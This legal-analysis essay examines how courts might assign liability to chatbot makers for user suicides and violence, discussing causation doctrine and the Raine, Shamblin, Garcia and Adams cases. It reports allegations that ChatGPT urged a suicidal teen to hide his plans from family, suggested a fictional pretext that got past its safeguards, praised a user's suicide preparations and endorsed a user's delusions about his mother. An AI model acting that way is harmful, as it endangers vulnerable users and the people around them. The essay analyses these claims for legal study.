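Even with a perfect count of the harm to users in general, a jury would not know what happened to one of them. If chatbots raised the number of suicides among their users by 1%, only about one in a hundred of the users who died would have survived if they had not used a chatbot. A bereaved family would therefore need evidence about their own relative that raises the probability that a chatbot caused the death from about 1% to more than 50%. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts that negligence and wrongful-death claims will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case.

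### What the plaintiff must show

Specific causation starts with whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Adam Raine's family believe he would still be alive "but for ChatGPT", as Lubin (2025) reported in *A California teen died by suicide*. Legally, however, the family has to compare what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI had offered a safer ChatGPT, rather than no ChatGPT at all.

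California juries use the substantial-factor test to decide causation. The state's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. A factor normally fails the test if the same harm would have occurred without it. The main exception is for independent causes that were each sufficient to cause the harm. For example, if two fires merge and destroy a house, the people who started them are both liable, even though either fire alone would have destroyed it.

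Defendants are also generally liable only for foreseeable harm, meaning the kinds of harm a reasonable person could have anticipated. They need not have anticipated exactly how it would happen. In a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about suicide. By May 2024 OpenAI had written instructions for how its models should respond to suicidal users, which shows that it expected some users to be suicidal.

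Under the rule that a defendant takes the victim as found, someone who carelessly knocks over a man with brittle bones must pay for the fracture, even if a healthier man would only have bruised. The Californian with bipolar disorder whose suit Law360 described can rely on this rule, so OpenAI cannot escape liability by showing that a person without the disorder would have been unharmed. But he must still prove that ChatGPT made his condition worse, and he can recover only for the worsening, not for the illness he already had.

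### Suicide as an independent act

For a long time, courts usually refused to hold anyone liable for another person's suicide. They treated the suicide as a superseding cause, a later and independent act that breaks the causal chain between the defendant's conduct and the death. Under this rule, if a careless driver injured a man who became depressed and killed himself a year later, the driver would pay for the injury but not the death, because the man had chosen to die.

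Courts developed exceptions where that reasoning seemed weak. One covers people whose injuries left them unable to understand what they were doing or to resist the impulse. Another covers hospitals and jails, which may have a duty to prevent people in their care or custody from harming themselves. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), the California Court of Appeal added an exception for intentional wrongs. The defendants had allegedly threatened and humiliated a man in front of his friends and business associates, and he killed himself. The court held that his family could recover if the defendants had meant to cause him serious distress and their conduct was a substantial factor in his death.

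None of these exceptions fits a chatbot perfectly. *Tate* requires an intent to cause distress, and nobody has produced evidence that an AI company intended this. The exception for an irresistible impulse could help the family of someone who died while delusional, but the family would first have to prove that the chatbot caused or worsened the delusion. The exception for hospitals depends on a special relationship. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California declined to impose a hospital's duty on pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT owes its users no more than those pastors did. The Raines can reply that contributing to a suicide is different from failing to prevent one.

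Plaintiffs probably have a better argument in a general principle of injury law. A later act does not excuse a defendant if the defendant's conduct was careless because it risked that act. If a company should have stopped its chatbot from encouraging suicide because a user might then die by suicide, it would be odd to treat the user's suicide as an unrelated event.

*Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019) is the best-known American decision about words that led to a suicide. In 2014 Michelle Carter, who was 17, spent days urging her 18-year-old boyfriend, Conrad Roy, to kill himself. He began an attempt, became frightened and stopped. She told him by phone to resume, and she did nothing to get him help. A Massachusetts judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction.

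The trial judge found that Roy had been acting on his own until he stopped, and that Carter's instruction then overpowered his will. The judge did not blame her earlier messages for the death. The high court accepted this reasoning and limited the crime to reckless pressure that overcomes a person's will to live. Frances, Pierre and Simpson (2026), in *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*, say the case established that words can be treated much like a murder weapon. This makes the decision sound broader than it was, because general encouragement would not have been enough.

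*Carter* is a criminal case from another state and does not bind a California judge. It still helps the Raines, because the court rejected the idea that suicide always breaks the chain of causation. They also face a lower standard of proof than the prosecution did. But none of the messages they quote is as direct as Carter's instruction to resume. Nobody recorded the call in which she gave that instruction, so the prosecution relied on a text she later sent to a friend, whereas a chatbot case normally has a record of the exact words.

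### Two accounts of Adam Raine's death

Matthew and Maria Raine and OpenAI rely largely on the same conversations to dispute whether ChatGPT caused a boy's death. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* describes a boy who started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, came to treat it as his closest confidant, and died the following April. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that a "full reading" of his chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

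| Subject | The parents allege | OpenAI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Family | ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his mother and from leaving a sign of his plans for his family to find | Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to trusted people and that they ignored him |
| Warnings | OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened | ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times |
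| Safeguards | OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm in May 2024 and February 2025 | Adam circumvented the safeguards and broke the terms of use |
| Origins | His use of ChatGPT and his messages about self-harm rose steeply in early 2025 | He had had suicidal thoughts for years and found information elsewhere |

The allegation about his family bears most directly on the but-for question. On 27 March, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to. His father, Matthew Raine (2025), told the Senate that ChatGPT also claimed to know Adam better than his own brother did. The parents would still have to show that Adam would otherwise have left the sign and that someone would have seen it in time.

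The parents' complaint gives some support to OpenAI's reply, which is quoted in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Three days before that exchange, Adam told ChatGPT that he had tried to let his mother notice an injury and that she had said nothing. If the people around him had missed clear appeals for help, one more sign might not have saved him. But what he told ChatGPT shows only how he saw their reactions. His texts and calls, and testimony from relatives, friends and teachers, would be better evidence of whom he told and how they responded.

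The 377 flags would prove that OpenAI's software could detect the danger, which matters for foreseeability, but not that any employee knew of it. Of the flagged messages, 181 scored above 50% for self-harm and only 23 above 90%. The timing of the scores also matters. The parents allege that the software analysed every message in real time, but OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so someone could run old messages through it after a death. OpenAI's server records would show which scores existed while Adam was alive and how the company had programmed its systems to respond to them.

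The last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm. This supports the claim that the safeguards were defective, but it weakens the claim that OpenAI's systems detected the danger that night but did not act on it. His parents respond that months of earlier messages should have made the photograph's meaning obvious.

If OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals is right, ChatGPT did not simply encourage him, and the parents concede that it repeatedly suggested he seek help. *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* (Mukesh, 2025) reports that The Washington Post counted 74 suicide warnings in account data from the family's lawyers. The totals may differ because OpenAI also counts suggestions to talk to trusted people. What ChatGPT said around each referral matters more than the total, since a hotline number is a poor safeguard if the rest of the message gives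 dangerous information. Judging the referrals would require the complete log, because the complaint shortens many of ChatGPT's replies and in one place replaces a reply with a bracketed note that ChatGPT resisted and gave crisis resources.

To connect the weakened safeguards to the death, the parents must show that the old rules would have made a difference. Before May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted or depicted self-harm. The new instructions required it to listen, encourage the user to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content but still forbade the model to encourage or enable self-harm. Some of the alleged replies would have broken the new rules too, so the fault may lie in the model's failure to follow its instructions rather than in the instructions.

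The timing only partly supports the parents' case. They say Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, which fits their claim that the February change drew him in. But they also say ChatGPT was already discussing methods of suicide with him by January, so the change cannot explain how those discussions began. His growing distress could also have driven both his heavier use and his darker messages.

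OpenAI says that Adam bypassed the safeguards, partly by claiming that he was asking about a fictional character. His parents allege that ChatGPT had suggested he could give a creative purpose as a reason for asking. The full chat log would show who raised the idea first. OpenAI also says that he used ChatGPT without the parental permission its rules required, according to Gizmodo, but that breach does little to show what caused his death. The company uses both points to argue that his misuse "directly and proximately" caused or contributed to the harm, as quoted by PC Gamer.

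Both sides accept that Adam's suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT. His parents quote a message in which he said they began when he was about 11. This does not defeat their claim, because a defendant can be liable for harming someone who was already vulnerable, but it makes but-for causation harder to prove. OpenAI also says that he got detailed information from another AI platform and a website about suicide, and that he told ChatGPT a new medication was making his suicidal thoughts worse. If he would have used the same information from another source, ChatGPT's information may have made no difference. OpenAI would still have to answer the allegation that ChatGPT persuaded him to keep his plans secret.

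According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned in their last conversation that Adam had chosen a date in August for his suicide. He died within hours, in April. This detail helps the parents more than most because it suggests that something may have changed that night. The conversation is an obvious possible cause, although he had also allegedly obtained alcohol with ChatGPT's help. The law treats bringing a death forward as causing it, so OpenAI could not win merely by showing that he might have died in August. On the public evidence, the parents have a strong case that ChatGPT contributed to his isolation and a less certain one that a safer ChatGPT would have saved his life.

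### Gathering the evidence

A complete chat log should include deleted conversations, uploaded images, exact times and any details ChatGPT had stored in its memory. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively, and that the company had filed the transcripts with the court under seal. In December 2025 it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. Releasing most of the record lets outsiders check both accounts, but it reduces the privacy of a dead child and anyone he wrote about.

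The log also has to record which version of the model wrote each reply, because a test of one version of GPT-4o may reveal little about another. The Raines cite OpenAI's own later tests, in which GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly every time in single-question tests, but only 73.5% of the time in longer exchanges. The results show that the model could fail in longer conversations, but not why it gave Adam a particular answer.

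A more informative test would run Adam's conversations through the same version of GPT-4o many times, first with the instructions in force in 2025 and then with the earlier rule requiring refusal. If the dangerous replies disappeared under the earlier rule, the parents would have good evidence that the change in instructions affected the replies. The experiment would still not show how Adam would have responded to a refusal. He might have told someone or gone to another website.

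Medical records may show things that chat logs cannot, such as when symptoms began, which drugs a doctor prescribed, and whether the person got better or worse before the heavy chatbot use. School records, sleep data and conversations with other people can show how the person was doing between appointments. In Adam's case, the lawyers will also want to examine other strains in his life, including the loss of his place on the basketball team and a bowel condition that led him to switch to online schooling.

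A company's search for such evidence can become very personal. In September 2025, OpenAI asked the Raines for footage of Adam's memorial services, a list of attendees, and the names of everyone who had supervised him in the previous five years. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the requests "despicable". OpenAI has since said it seeks only information relevant to the case, most recently in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

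OpenAI's request for the names of people who had supervised Adam is the easiest to defend. Teachers and coaches could describe him before he used ChatGPT, and the five years the request covers reach back roughly to the age when he said his suicidal thoughts began. The request for memorial records is harder to justify. A list of mourners might identify friends he had confided in, but OpenAI could ask for the names of his close friends instead. What people said about him at a memorial is also poor evidence of his state of mind before he died. California gives litigants wide access to information, but its constitution protects privacy, so a judge has to weigh the seriousness of the intrusion against the need for the evidence. A narrower request would serve OpenAI's legitimate purpose with much less distress to the family.

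Coordinating the cases also affected how the parties gathered evidence. In February 2026 a judge joined the Raines' case to 11 others over the family's opposition (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The order barred new discovery motions until a coordination judge took over, though the parties still had to negotiate outstanding requests. The plaintiffs' lawyers who sought coordination expected the litigation to involve terabytes of data and many expert witnesses. Sharing the company's records will spare each family from demanding them separately.

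### What an expert may tell the jury

Psychiatrists can examine a living plaintiff, but after a suicide they have to reconstruct the person's state of mind. One method is the psychological autopsy, in which an expert interviews people who knew the deceased and studies medical records, writings and recent events. Researchers in Los Angeles developed it in the 1950s to help the coroner decide whether unexplained deaths were suicides. It is less suited to measuring how much each of several causes contributed to an undisputed suicide. Grieving relatives may also remember events differently after reading the chat log.

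In the interview published by Frances and colleagues, the forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson expects diagnosis to be fairly straightforward and causation to be much harder to prove. He predicts that a company will first argue that heavy chatbot use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. The best evidence against that argument is the order of events. The use is harder to call a symptom if the plaintiff slept normally, worked and had no unusual beliefs until months after it began, though the illness might still have been developing unnoticed.

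Before a jury hears an expert's opinion, a judge decides whether it is reliable enough. Federal courts apply *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. Under *Daubert*, the judge considers whether the expert's method is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers and how widely the field accepts it. When the case returned to a federal appeals court in 1995, the court ruled against the families. It held that if they relied on statistics, those statistics had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects, because only then would the drug more likely than not have caused a given child's defects. No study of chatbots and suicide or psychosis comes close to showing that chatbots more than double the risk.

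California's state courts follow *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), which requires judges to reject expert opinion that is speculative, relies on material an expert could not reasonably use, or does not follow from the material cited. In that case, an expert for a small dental-implant company estimated its lost profits at between $220 million and more than $1 billion, largely by comparing it with the industry's largest companies. The state supreme court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the estimate. *Sargon* will govern the coordinated suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, while *Daubert* applies to federal cases such as Emma's against Google.

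An expert who told a jury that a plaintiff "had AI psychosis" would be open to challenge under either test. Researchers do not agree on what the label means, and nobody knows how often clinicians would apply it wrongly. The expert would do better to diagnose a recognised disorder, list its possible causes and explain which ones the evidence rules out. For Ms. A, the medical professional who became psychotic after using GPT-4o, the expert would have to address her 36 hours without sleep. An opinion that left out the sleep loss would probably fail, because it would not follow from her medical history.

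An expert's opinion may be most defensible if it claims only that a chatbot worsened an existing patient's symptoms. The expert could testify that the patient already had a delusion, that the chatbot endorsed it on particular dates, and that the symptoms worsened soon afterwards while sleep and medication stayed the same. A judge could still exclude the inference of causation as speculative, but it would be a smaller inference than concluding that a chatbot made a healthy person psychotic.

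Experts may also use software to analyse logs that are too long for anyone to read in full. California has a separate rule, from *People v. Kelly* (1976), that requires new scientific techniques to be generally accepted but usually doesn't apply to ordinary medical opinion. A company could invoke it against an expert who used a language model to count sycophantic messages, and cite the mixed agreement between Moore and colleagues' model and their human raters. The plaintiff's lawyers could reduce that risk by having people check every message that matters.

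The Raines depend less on expert testimony than plaintiffs who allege psychosis do. Jurors can read what ChatGPT wrote to the Raines' 16-year-old son about hiding his plans, and can judge without a theory of mental illness whether it might have kept him silent. They may still need a psychiatrist to explain how much his earlier suicidal thoughts, his medication and his other troubles had already endangered him.

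## Choosing a legal claim against the maker

A plaintiff must prove what caused the injury and also needs a legal claim against the chatbot's maker. Most plaintiffs bring several claims in case a judge rejects some. Zane Shamblin, 23, died by suicide in mid-2025 after what his parents describe as a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT. They brought nine claims against OpenAI, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' bulletin *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), including defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair competition and deliberate encouragement of suicide. The claims rest on largely the same facts but require the parents to prove different things about OpenAI.

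### Strict liability for a defective design

Under strict liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The Supreme Court of California adopted this rule in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a power tool injured a man in his home workshop. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* quotes the court's aim of making manufacturers bear the cost rather than injured people "who are powerless to protect themselves". The plaintiff must show that the product was defective, that someone used it in a foreseeable way, and that the defect caused the harm. The advantage for the Shamblins is that they would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI was careless.

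A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a loader that injured its operator on a building site, the California Supreme Court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limited this test to designs that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Jurors know that a car should not explode while stopped at a traffic light, but not how its frame should bend in a particular collision. They can probably also judge, without an engineer's help, that a homework helper should not ask a suicidal boy to hide his plans from his family, as the Raines allege ChatGPT did. A claim that OpenAI gave users' approval too much weight in training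 is harder to judge from everyday experience, as with the car's frame.

Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff only has to show that the design caused the injury. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what its cost and drawbacks for users would have been. Many other states instead require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

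National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that language models may not fit this analysis because no programmer wrote the harmful reply. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words over others. In California, however, that uncertainty should hurt the company being sued, which has the burden of proof. Some safeguards also work even if no one understands why the model chose its words.

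### Ending or redirecting a suicidal conversation

One such safeguard is software outside the model that counts signs of suicidal intent and intervenes after several. It could end the conversation, or redirect it by making the chatbot stop discussing suicide in detail, give a crisis number and urge the user to contact a particular person. The Shamblins argue that OpenAI could feasibly have built a chatbot that ended such conversations.

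The Raines say OpenAI already had the means to end conversations, because ChatGPT refuses requests for song lyrics and other copyrighted material. Their examples don't quite prove this. In one, ChatGPT refused to make a picture of a public figure but continued the conversation by offering other help. Anthropic provides better evidence that ending conversations is feasible, because in August 2025 it gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive ones. But it told them not to do so when a user might be at imminent risk of self-harm, which suggests that it thought leaving such a person alone was dangerous.

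Ending conversations could prevent a lot of harm. It would have interrupted Shamblin's last four hours with ChatGPT, when the chatbot allegedly praised his preparations and repeatedly asked if he was ready. Safeguards also tend to weaken in long conversations, so stopping one early removes some of the danger. A rule that counted Adam Raine's earlier messages could have ended his conversation weeks before his last photograph, which a rule that judged each message alone would have missed.

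A rule that cut off ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent would affect roughly 1.2 million people a week, by OpenAI's estimate. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at the world's average rate, about 1,400 would die each week. Even if all 1,400 were among the 1.2 million, the rule would cut off more than 850 people for each one who was about to die. Suppose it saved a tenth of the 1,400, or about 140 people. It would still cause more deaths than it prevented if losing the conversation led as few as one in 8,500 of the others to kill themselves. Nobody has measured either effect. Some users would also learn to hide their suicidal thoughts, and others would move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

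Redirecting the conversation keeps most of the benefit of ending it, without abandoning the user. OpenAI therefore has a reasonable argument for not ending these conversations, but a weak one for letting ChatGPT keep discussing a suicide plan. OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals in Adam's case, but this is only a partial defense if ChatGPT went on discussing his plan afterwards.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

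All of this assumes that the chatbot is a product. National Law Review notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court filings, and strict liability does not normally cover services. Courts have also long refused to treat ideas as products, so the publisher of a book that inspires a crime is not strictly liable for it.

The most important ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a May 2025 order by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. Garcia complained about what the chatbots wrote, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. She also complained that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. The judge held that Character.AI was a product insofar as the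 claims arose from defects in the app, but not insofar as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. She relied partly on a Florida trial court's ruling that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product, in a case where a pedestrian blamed the app for distracting a driver.

The division between complaints about the app and complaints about its words is sensible, but the judge's explanation weakens it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Every chatbot reply depends on the chatbot's design, so taken literally, her reasoning would turn any complaint about its words into a complaint about the app. Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope.

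Google relied on this weakness in May 2026, when it asked a court to dismiss the suit over Jonathan Gavalas's death. It argued that his father's complaints about Gemini's design are really complaints about its output, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). Google said courts have consistently rejected such product claims because they would apply rules made for physical objects to ideas and their effect on listeners. It also argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability, as Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports. Unlike a mass-produced ladder, which a jury can inspect, Gemini may answer the same question differently each time.

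The objection that a chatbot's output varies is the easier one to answer, because researchers can measure how often a model behaves in a certain way. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo. Both models were given the same conversations, so a difference that large comes from their design. It also suggests that OpenAI had a less dangerous design available when it released GPT-4o, though GPT-4 Turbo was worse at discouraging self-harm.

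The objection about ideas is harder to answer, and hardest for sycophancy, which comes from how a company trains a model but reaches the user only as words. Plaintiffs can point out that sycophancy favours no particular idea, as Chandra and colleagues' model illustrates. A tendency to agree with whatever the user believes is therefore more like a property of the machine than the message of a book. The *Garcia* order gives this argument some support, since the judge treated human mannerisms as part of the design even though they also appear in the text. A product claim is safest when it rests on missing age checks and weakest when it rests on a single cruel sentence.

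California's trial courts have been less receptive to such claims. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court rejected product liability claims against several social media companies but let a negligence claim continue. Her ruling does not bind the San Francisco judge hearing the OpenAI cases. A month later, a federal judge in the Bay Area instead examined each disputed feature separately. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* says courts have typically viewed software as a service, but the California decision it cites was about sales tax on programs delivered as punch cards, which makes it weak authority on liability for injuries.

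### Failure to warn

A well-designed product can still be defective if it lacks an adequate warning. In California the plaintiff must show that the company knew of the risk or could have known of it from the science of the time. The plaintiff must also show that ordinary users would not have recognised the risk and that a warning would have made a difference. This claim appeals to plaintiffs because a warning costs almost nothing, so a company cannot easily defend leaving it out.

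OpenAI's own statements help plaintiffs prove that it knew of the risk. In August 2025, the company acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and said it had "learned over time" that this was so. Adam Raine's parents allege that it had been hiding this from the public. But Adam died in April 2025, and a company cannot warn of a danger that nobody could yet have discovered, so his parents need records showing what OpenAI's staff knew, or should have found out, by then. Later plaintiffs will find knowledge easier to prove, but OpenAI can argue that the risk was already public.

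The weak point of a failure-to-warn claim is whether anyone would have heeded the warning. Under Florida law, a user who ignores a warning label, or already knows the risk, loses the claim. Character.AI's founders argued that Garcia had to show a habit of reading warnings or restricting her son's use of technology. The judge disagreed and accepted, at that stage, Garcia's statement that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the danger. A warning is more likely to work on a parent than on someone already attached to a chatbot. Shamblin was an adult, so his parents have to argue that a warning would have made him more sceptical and led him to seek help.

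### Negligence and the duty to users

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming someone, and a breach of that duty that causes harm. It does not depend on whether a chatbot is a product, and it makes the company's conduct the issue. The Raines allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week so that it could launch the model a day before a Google event, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. Much of this would be irrelevant under strict liability, because the jury would be judging the chatbot. But negligence plaintiffs must prove carelessness, and must first persuade a judge that the company owed them a duty.

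*Nally v. Grace Community Church* is the main obstacle in California. Kenneth Nally was 24 when he killed himself in 1979, after pastors at his church counselled him. His parents said the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The Supreme Court of California held that counsellors who are not therapists have no general duty to do so, even when they can foresee a suicide. It reasoned that the pastors did not have the control over Nally that a hospital has over its patients. The court also feared that liability would discourage people from offering help, and noted that five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined him in the weeks after an earlier suicide attempt.

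OpenAI has even less control over a user than a pastor has over a visitor. The court's worry about discouraging help also applies to OpenAI, because a company that feared being sued over every suicide might make its chatbot refuse to talk to anyone who was sad. But Nally's pastors had encouraged him to see doctors, so the case is a weak defense against the Raines' claim that ChatGPT made things worse. California law generally holds people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, and a company that creates a danger can be liable without having a special relationship with the person it injures.

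The judge in *Garcia* made a similar distinction under Florida law. She found no authority for treating Character.AI's control over its app like a hospital's custody of a patient. But she held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty, because the company had released a product that created a foreseeable risk the company could control. Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed. In Florida, that claim typically requires offensive physical contact, and the conduct must be aimed at the plaintiff or happen in her presence. Character.AI's messages went to Sewell's phone, and Garcia, his mother, didn't know about them.

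### Deception and unlicensed practice

Consumer-protection laws allow plaintiffs to challenge what a company told the public rather than what its chatbot did to one person. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and can recover it or obtain an order to stop the practice, but cannot get damages for a death. The order is usually more valuable to a bereaved family than the money. Google argues that Gavalas's father has alleged no basis for a claim under this law.

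Florida's equivalent does allow damages, and Garcia used it to challenge characters that insisted they were real people. The judge let the claim proceed because Garcia alleged that her son Sewell had believed them. Garcia also complained of characters labelled as therapists, but she never specifically alleged that Sewell thought they were licensed. A false statement on the app supports recovery only if it deceived the injured person. Garcia also kept a claim for unjust enrichment, which requires a defendant to give back a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. The judge was not ready to say that access to the chatbots had adequately compensated Sewell for his personal data.

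State attorneys general can often seek penalties without identifying a deceived user. The eight states that sued in October 2026 allege that OpenAI built a façade of safety. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' examples include OpenAI's broken promise to use more of its computing power for safety research, its largely abandoned non-profit status, and ratings that described the app as suitable from age 12 or 13. The promise about computing power and the age ratings are stronger examples because they are specific enough to check, whereas a judge may dismiss "trustworthy and reliable" as ordinary sales talk. But that promise would matter only if consumers cared about it when they chose ChatGPT.

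If a chatbot claims professional qualifications, its maker can also be accused of practising without a licence. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed medical practitioners and supplied licence numbers, as reported in Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This claim is attractive to a state because officials can check a licence number in minutes and do not have to prove that a patient got worse.

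Private plaintiffs have extended this idea. The Shamblins say that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition because ChatGPT effectively practised psychotherapy, using clinical empathy and open-ended questions to change how their son felt. The parents of a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose make a similar claim about medical advice. These claims can succeed even if ChatGPT never called itself a doctor, but they are much weaker without that label. Friends and clergy also listen sympathetically and ask open questions, and *Nally* shows that California's courts are reluctant to hold them to a therapist's standard. The lack of a licence also proves little about what caused the harm, because advice can be good or bad whether or not the person giving it is licensed.

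### Assisting suicide

Section 401 of California's Penal Code makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person to commit suicide. A family cannot prosecute anyone, but it can use the statute in a negligence claim. Under negligence per se, courts presume that a defendant who broke a safety law was careless if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of injury. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, four of the eight suits described in the lawyers' request to coordinate the OpenAI cases rely on Section 401. They include the Shamblins' suit, which also alleges manslaughter, but not the Raines'.

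A jury can compare the statute's words with the chat log, which makes this claim appealing. If ChatGPT told a man he was ready to die, "encourage" is a fair description. But the statute also requires that the encouragement be deliberate. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a case over a song by Ozzy Osbourne, a California appeals court read the section to require active and intentional participation in the events leading to a suicide. A program is not a person who can commit a felony, and no public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew of Shamblin or wanted him to die. Shamblin's parents argue that OpenAI acted deliberately when it designed ChatGPT to stay engaged with suicidal users, but choosing that design is different from deliberately encouraging a suicide. A California law in force since January 2026 stops companies from arguing that their AI acted autonomously, but it does not prove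 intent.

One ruling gives plaintiffs a little hope. Garcia relied on a Florida law against intentionally simulating sexual activity online in front of a child, and her negligence per se claim survived even though that law also requires intent. But the judge noted that both sides offered only conclusory statements on whether the chats counted as simulated sex, and she did not discuss whose intent would matter. A company that argued the point properly would have a good chance of winning. A Section 401 claim is a powerful accusation, but families would be unwise to rely on it alone.

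### Duties to people the user attacks

Three groups of suits concern violence against people who may never have used a chatbot:

| Attack | Plaintiffs | What they say about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Suzanne Adams, killed by her son in Connecticut, August 2025 | Her estate and, in a separate suit, her son's | ChatGPT endorsed his belief that she was plotting against him |
| Florida State University, April 2025 | A victim's widow | It ignored obvious warning signs or had no means of noticing them |
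| Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, February 2026 | Families in 7 suits and survivors in 30 | It closed the attacker's account eight months earlier but did not tell the police |

People usually have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. California's best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 a student, Prosenjit Poddar, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. The state supreme court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. In *Thompson v. County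 of Alameda* (1980), the court refused to extend such a duty to a case where a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood.

*Tarasoff* depends on the therapist's relationship with the patient and training in judging danger. OpenAI can argue that it has neither. It can also cite *Nally*, because a court that would not treat a pastor as a therapist is unlikely to treat a software company as one. Plaintiffs therefore have a stronger claim if they can show that the chatbot helped create the danger.

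The Adams estate has the best case of this kind. When Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, wrote that she and a friend had tried to poison him, ChatGPT allegedly described this as part of a coordinated assassination attempt, according to Courthouse News. The complaint says ChatGPT turned the mother who supported him into "an enemy that posed an existential threat to his life" (Fortune, 2025). If this is right, the person at risk was obvious, and the chatbot made her seem more threatening to him. The estate can argue this without relying on *Tarasoff* or showing that an employee read the chats. It can also claim strict liability, because California has protected bystanders injured by defective products since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). Its main difficulty is evidence. When it sued, it said OpenAI had refused to give it the full chat history, and Soelberg had been in trouble with alcohol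 and had threatened suicide years before he used ChatGPT.

The Florida State suit is harder to assess. The widow says the gunman's long conversations with ChatGPT would have alerted any reasonable person to his plans. According to Law360, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Both positions may be partly right, since a chat log can look alarming to someone who reads it after a shooting, even if nobody at the company read it beforehand. *Tarasoff* gives the widow little help, because in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991) a Florida appeals court declined to adopt it even for psychiatrists. The foreseeable-risk rule that helped Garcia suits her better, but she would have to show that ChatGPT increased the danger, not merely that the gunman used it while he prepared.

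OpenAI could hardly claim ignorance in the Tumbler Ridge suits. The attacker killed eight people, and the plaintiffs say the company had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026). Employees had allegedly warned that she posed a real threat. The September complaints accuse executives of putting the company's image ahead of safety, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). According to the New York Times (2026), the survivors mainly argue that OpenAI should have called the police when it closed the account.

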